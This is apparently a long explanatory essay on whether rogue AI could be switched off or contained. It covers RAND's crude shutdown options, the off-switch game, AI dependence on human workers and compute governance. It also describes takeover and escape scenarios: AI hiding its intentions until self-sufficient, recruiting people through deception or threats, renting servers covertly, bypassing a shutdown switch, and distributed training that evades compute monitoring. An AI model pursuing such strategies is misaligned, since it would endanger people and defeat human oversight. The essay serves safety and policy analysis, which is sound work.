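If copies of a dangerous system were running worldwide, governments would have to consider much cruder methods. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three that the United States could conceivably use alone and at short notice.

The most violent way to switch off an AI is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work on real equipment. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Vermeer estimates that producing a strong enough pulse over even a tenth of the Earth's land might take about 150 detonations, which other nuclear powers could easily mistake for the start of a war. The attack would also make sense only if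 it harmed the AI more than it harmed people. If the AI survived on shielded machines or recovered from backups, people would have destroyed the power and communications they needed to fight it.

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the copies from spreading and working together, but the internet has no central switch. It has more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet, over 600 existing or planned undersea cables, and many private and satellite links. A shutdown would need the cooperation or control of organisations in many countries, and a capable AI might find routes that remained open. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the system. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet.

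The remaining option is to fight AI with AI. Vermeer describes one kind of program that would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing time the rogue system needs, and another that would find its copies and delete them. The first is an attempt to regain leverage by depriving every copy of compute at once. These tools might work better than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and their makers could run them on whole data centres while the rogue system had only the computers it could get access to. But they do not exist, and a program with enough freedom to defeat a rogue AI may also be hard to control.

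Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on plans agreed before a crisis. This conclusion applies to the worst case. The study deliberately excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and Vermeer expects more targeted responses to work better wherever authorities know what to target. The study also assumes an AI that can function without human maintainers, which no system today can do. A less independent system would still need replacement parts after it had spread, but it could do a lot of damage before a lack of parts stopped it.

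### Would a system leave its switch alone?

So far the system has not interfered with its own shutdown, but a system that plans ahead might, for example by disabling the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues worked out when a machine would have a reason to leave humans in control of the switch.

The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot's only aim is to make the outcome as good as possible for the person, but it is uncertain of its plan's value to them, $U$. It can carry out the plan at once, which amounts to bypassing the switch; turn itself off, for a value of zero; or tell the person about the plan and wait for them to let it go ahead or switch it off.

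Say the robot is considering a new electricity contract for a household. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the contract would save the household €100 and a 40% chance that it would cost €80. The household knows which is true. The robot's options have these expected values:

- Sign at once: $0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 80 = 28$
- Turn itself off: $0$
- Wait for the household's decision: $0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 0 = 60$

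Waiting is best, because the household will stop the robot in exactly those cases where the contract is bad. In general, the robot's gain from leaving the decision to a person who always chooses correctly is

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0),$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value. It is €32 here, and it can never be negative. If the robot were certain that the contract would save €100, though, signing and waiting would both be worth €100, and it would have nothing to gain from keeping the switch.

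People also make mistakes. If the household chooses wrongly with probability $e$, sometimes refusing a good contract and sometimes accepting a bad one, waiting is worth $60 - 92e$. Once $e$ exceeds about 35%, the robot does better to sign without asking. This threshold is lower when the robot is more confident that the contract is good. If it puts the chance of a good contract at 95%, signing at once is worth €91 and waiting is worth $95 - 99e$, so it does better to bypass the household at an error rate of just over 4%.

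The result depends heavily on the robot's aim. A robot that wanted the commission on the new contract would gain nothing from the household's veto and could only lose by waiting. For a machine to wait for a possible veto as the robot in the game does, developers would have to build it to care about what people want and to be unsure what that is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also take several facts about the switch as given, and these are largely the premises of the shutdown argument:

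| What the game takes as given | Premise it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| The switch works whenever the person can press it | Need and no substitute |
| There is one robot, with no copies elsewhere | Reach |
| The person hears the plan before the robot acts, and can judge it | Timely knowledge |
| Pressing the switch has no cost apart from losing the plan's value | Will |
| Once the robot is off, the outcome is worth exactly zero | Harm that ends with the supply |

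The game is therefore about corrigibility. It shows when a robot would leave a working switch alone, which does not support the claim that we can always switch AI off. A robot might allow a person to switch it off, but that person could be asleep or unaware that a second copy is running in another country.

### Where the argument holds

Defenders of the argument can drop the word "always" and still defend much of their claim. Their case is strongest for a very large model whose only copies run in data centres that its operator controls. The operator knows where the copies are and can turn off the servers directly, so it doesn't matter that backup batteries and diesel generators would delay a shutdown by the utility. Someone who stole the weights would need several data-centre GPUs to run them at a useful speed, although smaller models can already run on private hardware. If the operator did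 nothing, others could at least find the building, since sites this large show up on satellite images.

Even there, the weak points are still that the operator may miss the problem or prefer not to act. A switch can be worth having without undoing past harm, so the objection that harm can outlast the system is weaker than it looks. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that stopping the source may prevent further damage.

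According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started operating without permission in early 2026, but could not have withstood a determined effort by the company to shut them down. METR expected such activity to become harder to stop within months.

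## "It cannot destroy us, because it needs us"

A future AI system that could resist every attempt to switch it off might still have a reason to leave people alive, because it would stop working soon after they were gone. Samuel Butler similarly wrote in 1863 that machines would probably treat us kindly because they depend on us as we depend on "the lower animals". *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) builds on Butler's remark with a mathematical model of when such dependence protects people.

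### Both sides can lose

The modern argument is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades. In 2022 he wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. The research group AI Impacts replied in a blog post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is transformative AI), that both sides can lose such a conflict.

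An AI that killed the people who run its power stations and make its GPUs would destroy what keeps it running. GPUs last only about five to seven years, and replacing them takes a supply chain in which a few companies, scattered around the world, handle each step. Much of what their engineers know is not written down, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

A clever AI might learn to do all this work itself, but AI Impacts argues that it could not be confident of succeeding without practice. Most people are physically able to repair a watch, but few could do it on their first attempt. An AI that killed everyone before testing its skills would be risking its future on skills that might fail.

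The reasoning comes down to a comparison. Let $q$ be the chance that the AI could keep going without people, and $w$ the chance that it achieves its goals if it leaves them alive. If it has to survive to achieve those goals, killing everyone makes sense only when

$$q > w.$$

An AI that runs on today's industry has a $q$ close to zero, so it does better to leave people alone even if its prospects among them are poor.

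RAND reached a related conclusion in May 2025. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues asked whether an AI that set out to kill every human being could succeed. They expected to find no scenario in which it clearly could. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, people are numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team could not rule extinction out, but concluded that the AI would need four things:

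- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

According to Vermeer, the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. The AI would have to keep operating because some people would survive the initial collapse, and it would need to act against them too. RAND's version therefore does not assume that the AI wants to survive. Even an AI indifferent to its own survival would have to keep running until it had finished, unless the harm it had started continued without it.

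### If the power workers vanished

How long would an AI have power if everyone who works in the electricity industry vanished, leaving the equipment intact? In 2004 a reader asked the newspaper column The Straight Dope a similar question: how long would the lights stay on if zombies took over? Una's reply, *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, draws on many months in power-station control rooms to give estimates for each type of plant. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) considers small local grids with solar panels or wind turbines, batteries and automatic controls.

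| Source of power | How long it might run unattended | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many plants stop within 12–18 hours | Nobody answers critical alarms, which come every 1–3 hours, or refills the coal bunkers |
| Gas | About 1–3 days | Pipelines lose pressure |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | The plant needs a response from an operator |
| Hydro | Days or weeks | Equipment fails |
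| Wind or solar with batteries and automatic controls | Days, weeks or possibly years | Equipment fails |

The grid would fail before its best plants did. When one plant stops, the voltage drops and automatic devices disconnect other parts of the network to protect them. In the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants went offline within a few hours, even though operators were working to contain the failure. Una expects that with nobody at work, there would be scattered blackouts after four to six hours and the system would be unstable after twelve. Within 24 hours, most of the United States and Canada would be dark, apart from a few areas near hydroelectric dams. Ordinary rooftop solar would not help much, because many systems switch off when the grid fails.

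Without a crew, coal and nuclear plants that shut down might never restart, so the power might not come back. The US Energy Information Administration's *About 25% of U.S. power plants can start up within an hour* (2020) reports that many of these plants take more than half a day to reach full operation after a shutdown.

These figures are one engineer's estimates from 2004, when coal supplied half of American electricity. Newer research does little to improve on them. *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020), a study of utilities during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that almost all work on grid resilience concerns extreme weather or cyberattacks rather than missing staff. More automation may have lengthened the times since 2004, but the argument would change only if the grid could run without staff for years rather than days.

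Some chips would keep running after the grid failed. A data centre with the full 96 hours of diesel could in principle run for four days. Many sites would stop sooner because they store less fuel and their generators need someone to check the oil. A site with its own gas plant would probably lose its fuel supply within about two days.

Solar power could last much longer, but it would sustain only a tiny remnant of today's AI industry. A panel rated at 400 watts averages perhaps 80 watts over day and night. One DGX B300 server, which can hold a model the size of Kimi K2.5, would therefore need about 180 panels, with batteries for the night. If its cooling held up, the server might run for years before its parts wore out.

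### What self-sufficiency requires

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed the idea of a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. Her definition includes the supporting chips, robots and industry, and requires that the population could keep copying itself indefinitely without people.

Robots would first have to repair and eventually replace the power stations, the buildings and one another. The AI population could at first grow by making its software more efficient and fitting more copies on existing chips. To keep growing, it would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from them and build data centres to house the chips. Over longer periods it would also need new sources of energy and raw materials, and protection against hazards such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly lacked the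 necessary abilities.

Whether an AI could sustain itself without people depends on how people have deployed AI as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to run every power station and chip factory if it had robots in all of them. If companies had already installed those robots, the AI could carry on after everyone died. If people still did the physical work at the power stations, the same AI would have to build and deploy a robot workforce before its electricity ran out, and the grid example suggests it would have days to do so.

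Cotra doubts this would cause a long delay. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own production as soon as they can, because it would be faster and cheaper. She thinks regulation and other obstacles would delay this by no more than a couple of years. If she is right, the second world would soon turn into the first. She also expects a period in which nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient, because people will still be doing odd jobs throughout the industry and it will be unclear how hard those people would be to replace.

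### What the AI has to want and know

The comparison between $q$ and $w$ protects people only if the AI cares whether it survives. AI Impacts concedes this, but points out that it also matters to the opposing argument. The usual reason to expect an AI to kill everyone is that it has long-term goals and wants control of resources to pursue them. An AI with no long-term goals has less reason to attack.

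This argument is a good reply to the standard story about a power-seeking AI, but it does not cover an AI that pursues destruction for its own sake or one that carries out the wishes of a person who wants everyone dead. AI Impacts notes that some people kill others and then themselves, so an intelligent agent's need to survive doesn't always restrain it.

The AI must also know how much it depends on people, because it acts on its own estimate of $q$, which may be wrong. Una describes a gas plant whose operators barely touched the controls for three days at a time. An AI that studied the plant's records might conclude that the plant could run without people, and overlook the crews who keep gas flowing through the pipeline. If it acted on that mistake, both sides would lose, so an AI's dependence on people can make an attack irrational without preventing it.

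Lo and Zhao show that AI's dependence on humans can protect people even if the AI has no foresight. In their model, AI systems that share software and hardware sometimes fail together, and people restore them. If AI activity reduces the human population, fewer people are left to restore the systems. Each failure then leaves fewer AI systems, so they do less harm. Under the model's assumptions, an AI population that cannot restore itself can never drive the human population to zero.

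This feedback takes time, so it would help more against a gradual decline than against a sudden attack. Keeping the human population above zero is also minimal protection, since in the same model AI can depend on people without helping them enough for their numbers to grow. This protection weakens as AI systems become able to restore themselves, and once they can grow without people, the model allows them to eliminate the human population.

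### Waiting

An AI that cares about its survival and understands its position can cooperate until it no longer needs people, instead of attacking now. The comparison between $q$ and $w$ applies only to a single moment, and $q$ rises each time a robot takes over a maintenance job.

AI Impacts argues that people may struggle to tell whether a very capable AI is lying about its goals, but could much more easily spot one that practised making chips or running its own power grid. Asking an AI to prove it could rebuild itself from scratch would be obviously dangerous.

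However, people may see AI becoming self-sufficient and welcome it. If a chip maker announced next year that robots had run one of its factories for six months without staff, its share price would probably go up. No AI would have to arrange this in secret, because companies would pay for the robots and publish the results. Cotra's prediction that the industry will automate itself implies much the same. But she thinks steps towards self-sufficiency are useful to watch for, since a model that tried to take over the world would have to take them.

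### Ruling people instead of killing them

An AI that needs electricians could pay or threaten them instead of obeying or killing them. AI Impacts replies that it would have to win over everyone with the relevant skills, across many countries, which is much harder than persuading a chosen few. That is a serious obstacle to taking over the whole supply chain at once, but governments and large companies already get millions of people to keep it running. An AI that gained control of those institutions would not have to persuade each electrician separately.

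Holden Karnofsky's blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, describes how AI systems without bodies might gain control. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The argument assumes a system that can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer, and that costs far more to train than to run. The system need not be smarter than people. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That number is equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces.

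Those copies could earn money and recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises. The allies could buy property and rent servers in their own names, so the authorities would struggle to tell what the sites were for. Meanwhile, most of the AI systems would behave well and people would keep making more of them. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless isolated attacks and rise up when they have a real chance of winning.

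Karnofsky accepts that the possibility of shutdown would make this harder. The numbers come from an older forecast of computing costs, and the argument assumes that the AI systems share a goal and coordinate, so it is best read as an account of what might be possible. But it does counter the claim that an AI without a body is harmless, because people can do physical work for it.

RAND's approach has a gap because Vermeer's team asked what it would take to kill everyone, which people who seize power rarely do. In May 1940, after five days of fighting, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million people, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control of a population in a similar way could keep people working for as long as it needed them and decide later what to do with them. The comparison has limits, since Germany also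 had an army to occupy the country, and an AI would need people or robots to enforce its orders.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which two AI systems that run companies declare themselves the new government. After a war, the surviving people live comfortably under their rule. The systems then privately build enough robots for an economy that doesn't need people. Nobody notices, because people no longer have the authority to investigate such things. Once the robots are built, the systems kill the remaining people. The scenario is fiction and isn't evidence of how likely this outcome is, but it is consistent with the mutual-doom argument at every step, because the systems never kill people they still need.

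### Doing without present-day industry

The argument also assumes that a replacement for human industry would have to look roughly like the original, with its mines, chip factories and power stations. Much of Cotra and Lee's conversation in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is about whether robots could do all this work, but Cotra also imagines very capable AI systems directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. If these used common materials and little energy, an AI might need neither the grid nor the chip industry.

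No such technology exists. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find one, but thinks this might require a new approach that takes decades to develop. He compares the problem to flight. Engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but they cannot build one that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. People would also have to run the first experiments, so an AI that took this route would still depend on them at first.

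A less exotic possibility is that an AI could use what people left behind. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that a superintelligent AI could take over existing machines and use them to build better ones until it was self-sufficient. If the AI on the solar-powered server in the earlier example controlled two robots, they could collect the many panels, batteries and chips left in the empty cities around it and build more robots, which would collect more parts.

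This might fail in several ways. Robots made from car parts would probably be clumsier than the ones that built them, and the first two could break before they had made a decent replacement. Salvaged chips would run out or wear out, and the AI would then have to make its own. But today's chip industry is complicated partly because it has to make huge numbers of chips cheaply, and an AI in no hurry might get by with a slower, simpler method. Nobody knows how few machines would be enough. An AI that could wait for a proper robot workforce would have little reason to take the risk.

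### Survival and control

Given these objections, the argument supports a much narrower conclusion than its slogan suggests. An AI that understands its dependence on people and wants to survive has a strong reason not to kill all of them yet, but no comparable reason to let them stay in charge.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate three outcomes that people often lump together: human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation that some people survive, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future even if people remain alive and prosperous. They argue that extinction needs its own explanation, because even a global disaster would probably leave survivors who could adapt.

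An AI that needs people has a reason not to drive them extinct, and to avoid a collapse that would stop the power stations. But this need does not prevent disempowerment, because people can keep the machines running without having any say over what the machines do. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* notes that people protect bees because they need pollination. Beekeepers still decide where the hives go. Cotra likewise thinks that AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world while still relying on people for essential physical work.

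According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include lesser catastrophes. Someone who accepts the mutual-doom argument could reasonably lower their estimate of sudden extinction in the near future, but would have much less reason to lower their estimate of an AI takeover.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers why an AI that takes over might spare people, for instance because it cares about them slightly, and why it might not, for instance because killing many of them would make the takeover easier. Needing human labour is also a reason to spare people, but only for as long as the AI needs it.

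### How many people an AI population needs

Under Cotra's definition, self-sufficiency is all or nothing, and she calls it a late milestone. In her conversation with Lee, she also proposes measuring how many people are needed to sustain a given population of AI systems, which would show change earlier. She guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions, including the people who make chips, run power stations, mine raw materials and transport parts.

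Suppose an AI depended on 20 million workers, or about one person in 400. These workers would need food, hospitals and schools for their children, so the AI would have to keep a large part of civilisation going. It could hardly hide its control from so many people, or guard them all.

If automation cut the number to 5,000, about one person in 1.6 million, an AI might recruit that many with good salaries or hold them by force in a few places. According to Cotra, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors then becomes very important in takeover scenarios. The AI would still need "us" in the sense of needing some humans, but this would protect only those 5,000 and whoever supported them, and the AI could kill almost everyone else without endangering itself.

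A smaller workforce could also find it easier to resist. Five thousand people can agree to stop work more easily than 20 million, and each would matter more. Their leverage would depend on how hard they were to replace. If nobody else knew how to repair a particular machine, the AI would have to keep them willing to work. If it could put a camera and an earpiece on anyone and tell them what to do, it could replace a striker within the hour. Cotra therefore wants to know what skills the remaining people would need, as well as how many there would be.

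Lee doubts that the number of people needed could fall to thousands while people were still necessary. Robots might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone would have to be there for the last 1%, and people would also be needed to work on telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world. He thinks even a society where AI made all the important decisions might need tens of millions of people. If a thousand human bodies were enough, he argues, the AI could replace them with poor robots that broke down every week. On that view, the number might stay high for a long time and then fall quickly from thousands to zero, leaving little time to react to a low count.

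Experience that nobody has written down could also keep the number high. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories if everyone who worked in them disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on such tasks because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. The two expect full self-sufficiency at very different times, but they agree on much of the evidence that would change their minds, such as how many humanoid robots there are and how well the robots' hands work.

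Cotra's figure of tens of millions is a guess, and she would like someone to count properly. That would mean going through the whole supply chain, from power stations to the chip maker TSMC's factories, and recording which jobs people still do and which machines have taken over. Repeating the count every year would show how fast the number was falling.

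## Large sites as points of control

Anyone with satellite images can count AI's largest buildings, and several proposals for governing AI rely on this. Their advocates accept that a model's weights are easy to copy, but argue that governments can still control powerful AI because developers need enormous, conspicuous sites to build it. Depending on the proposal, a government would track the chips, threaten to sabotage the site or control its electricity.

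### Counting the chips

The first approach is called compute governance, and its fullest early statement comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The nineteen authors, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, start from the problem that most of what goes into AI is information, which spreads easily. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern for four reasons:

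- It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment.
- It is excludable. While one person uses a chip's computing power, nobody else can, and whoever holds the chip can keep others off it, if necessary by unplugging it.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one is.
- Few companies supply it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. TSMC relies on them to make most of the best AI chips, and NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

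Suppose a company secretly starts training a model it has promised not to build. If it bought 20,000 chips, an international registry of chip sales could reveal the purchase. If it rented them, the cloud company might have to report such a large job. Officials could then order the owner of the machines to stop the training.

Sastry and colleagues note that a satellite image shows a building but not which models run inside it. Most developers rent their machines, so officials would also need the machines' owners to report what customers do. Running one copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, which is too few to find reliably. They therefore think governments should regulate the training of powerful models as well as their use, because training needs a large site.

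Regulators also use compute to decide which models to look at. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that the number of operations used in training is the best available measure for this because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at $10^{26}$, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked.

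### Threatening sabotage

Compute governance needs the cooperation of chip makers and cloud companies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that would work between hostile countries. They expect that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. They argue that other countries would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and that knowing this would deter any country from trying.

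Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They describe a ladder of escalation:

1. Spies read the developer's internal messages.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training run, for instance by making GPUs fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks hit the cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles hit the data centre or its power plant.
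5. The conflict widens to many data centres, or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

This threat is aimed at governments, not at an AI, and it depends on the site being hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could still sabotage it during construction or recruit an insider.

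Barnett and Scher think that governments may, by default, end up threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, and they list destroying chip factories as one possible attack. But a threat works only if both sides know what would trigger it. A government might attack a data centre that serves ordinary customers because it mistakes the site for a superintelligence project. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to accept inspections to prevent such mistakes. They also want rivals to build large sites away from cities.

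### Controlling the electricity

A proposal from May 2026 would use utilities' existing authority to decide who gets a large grid connection. Before connecting a very large data centre, officials would ask who its customers are, whether it will train frontier models, and whether its emergency shutdown works. An independent body would check the answers. A site that passed could get its connection sooner or on better terms, and in an emergency the authorities could order the utility to cut the site's electricity use. The proposal presents this as one layer of defence among several.

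Utilities and grid operators can already order some cuts in electricity use for purposes unrelated to AI. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec has a special rate for cryptocurrency miners and can make them cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. In February 2021 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, ordered cuts of about 10,500 megawatts to keep its network from collapsing.

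Texas has since passed a law, Senate Bill 6 of 2025, that makes large customers easier to cut off. It covers sites of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility curtail them when ERCOT orders blackouts because of a power shortage. ERCOT can also tell large customers with enough backup generation to switch to it in an emergency. In January 2026 the board of PJM, whose area includes northern Virginia, backed a similar plan. New large customers could connect quickly, but would have to accept early curtailment in a shortage unless they brought new generation of their own.

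These rules show that a government can require a switch and give someone the authority to use it. But that authority covers only electricity shortages. If an AI agent at a Texas data centre were attacking hospitals while power was plentiful, Senate Bill 6 would give ERCOT no grounds to act.

Curtailment also does not necessarily stop any computing. Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that, during a heatwave in July 2026, the US Department of Energy told data centres on the East Coast to run on their own generators so that households could have more grid power for air conditioning. This relieves the grid as much as switching the servers off would, but it would not stop a dangerous AI system until the generators ran out of fuel.

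*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, a report from the think tank ITIF, points out that many AI workloads can move to another time or place when electricity is expensive. This makes curtailment cheaper and therefore easier to impose, but it also means a company may respond to a cut at one site by moving the work to another.

### What the proposals have in common

All of these proposals assume that developers can build the most dangerous AI only at sites that outsiders can find and shut down. Of the six conditions, a large site helps with timely knowledge, because officials know where to look. It also helps with reach and the lack of substitutes, because few other places can do the same work. It does little to create the will to act, and nothing to undo harm that has already spread.

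The proposals would not all fail together, because they rely on different features of the site:

| If this changes | Compute governance | Threat of sabotage | Control through the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites make their own power | Officials can still count the chips | Attackers gain another target, the power plant | The utility has nothing to cut |
| Developers spread training over many sites | Each site is harder to notice; sales records still help | One attack no longer stops the project | Each site may be too small for the rules |
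| A powerful model needs less compute | More developers stay below the thresholds | More projects to watch, including small ones | One site may be too small for the rules |

The threat of sabotage would probably weaken least if AI development moved to smaller sites. A spy can read a developer's messages whatever the size of the building, and a government that cannot destroy a rival's project can threaten the rival's other assets. But such threats would be a more dangerous deterrent, because they would start near the top of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted inspections could help in the far future if AI development becomes less centralised or needs less compute.

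### Bigger sites, but not all the chips

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024, more than tripling each year. Sastry and colleagues cited an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. A gigawatt site such as New Carlisle is far easier to find than the AI supercomputers they described, which used "dozens of megawatts".

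However, large sites do not all belong to the companies that make the best models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A government that watched only these companies would probably miss most of the chips. Epoch AI expects the top labs' share to rise within a few years, which would make watching them more useful.

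### Training in several places at once

Developers gather chips in one building so the chips can exchange results quickly during training. Each group of chips processes a different batch of text and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups combine their results before starting the next batch. This happens many thousands of times, so a slow connection would leave expensive chips idle.

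Groups of machines can train a model together while communicating less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers described in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines in several countries.

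That model was small. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training text, and then by six. Prime Intellect used a trillion fragments, so its training run took

$$6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{12} = 6 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations},$$

or less than a thousandth of California's threshold. It shows that training across continents works, but not that anyone could build a leading model this way without being noticed.

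The large developers spread training across sites too, mainly because no single site has enough power. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, in several data centres at once. Officials could still find these sites easily, and one company could still stop them all. Sabotaging one site would be less effective, though, because a developer that loses one of four sites can continue more slowly with the other three.

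Sastry and colleagues warned in a footnote that compute would become harder to detect if training across many data centres, or on weaker chips, became practical. How serious this would be depends on how much total compute a dangerous model needs.

### Kaplan's figure

In December 2026 Anthropic released an unusual amount of information about how its models are trained. OpenAI had proposed that developers limit their progress according to how well their models predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which publishes Anthropic's record on that measure. The post also contains a figure that bears directly on compute governance. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to Radar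 Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvement in algorithms.

We can work out what kind of site that requires. NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Training software might keep it 40% busy. Sastry and colleagues mention a cluster of 20,000 H100s that uses just over 25 megawatts before cooling. To reach $10^{26}$ operations, it would need

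$$\frac{10^{26}}{20{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 1.25 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or a little under five months. This is still a serious industrial project, with chips that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But 25 megawatts is only a third of the size at which Texas's curtailment law begins to apply, and about a fortieth of New Carlisle's computing load. If the developer divided the chips among ten sites, each would use about 2.5 megawatts and would be hard to tell from an ordinary commercial data centre. Newer chips would make the project smaller still.

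The day after Kaplan's post, backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, called the figure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute (*backslashN's Shortform*). One such plan would let researchers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If a much smaller cluster is enough, someone could use the published algorithms without the inspectors knowing.

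Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan's statement covers "most" of the models, so Anthropic's strongest could have used more. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that even with the algorithmic improvements of 2026, a model as good as Claude Fable 5.0 would take about $10^{26}$ operations. But a site too small to build the best model of 2026 may be big enough to build one that can do serious damage.

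Developers also test many ideas on smaller models before they settle on a design for the final training run, and a newcomer without Anthropic's algorithms would have to discover or obtain them. Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A secret project might therefore need far more chips than the final run requires, unless it could copy the results of other people's experiments.

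Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their machines, with its GPU-hours and purpose, and publish the share of compute that went into making AI more capable. In one of their examples, a company that agrees to slow down cuts that share from 66% to 20% and devotes about half of its compute to serving customers. They accept that a simple log would be easy to cheat, but argue that further auditing could keep the error to about 6%. This would remove the need to guess which single run is dangerous. The scheme would not constrain a company that did not take part, and inspectors would still need chip records to find one.

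Lowering the thresholds would also help, up to a point. The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations may still cover most of the Claude models in question. But each reduction brings in more developers, and regulators would have to examine many harmless models to find a few dangerous ones. Kaplan prefers testing what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models is already done by AI. These tests are a better guide to danger than a count of operations, but unlike satellite monitoring or a chip registry, they require access to the model.

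### Power without the grid

The grid-based proposal faces a more immediate difficulty, because many developers no longer want to wait for a grid connection. They are turning to behind-the-meter generation, electricity made at the site that uses it. *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that by October developers had announced more than 115 gigawatts of on-site gas plants for American data centres, over twice California's peak demand.

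Much of the announced capacity may never be built. Only 4.9 gigawatts were operating and another 15.8 were under construction, together less than a fifth of the total. "Off-grid" is also misleading for many of these projects, because some will use their own power plants until they are connected to the grid, and others will use both on-site and grid power.

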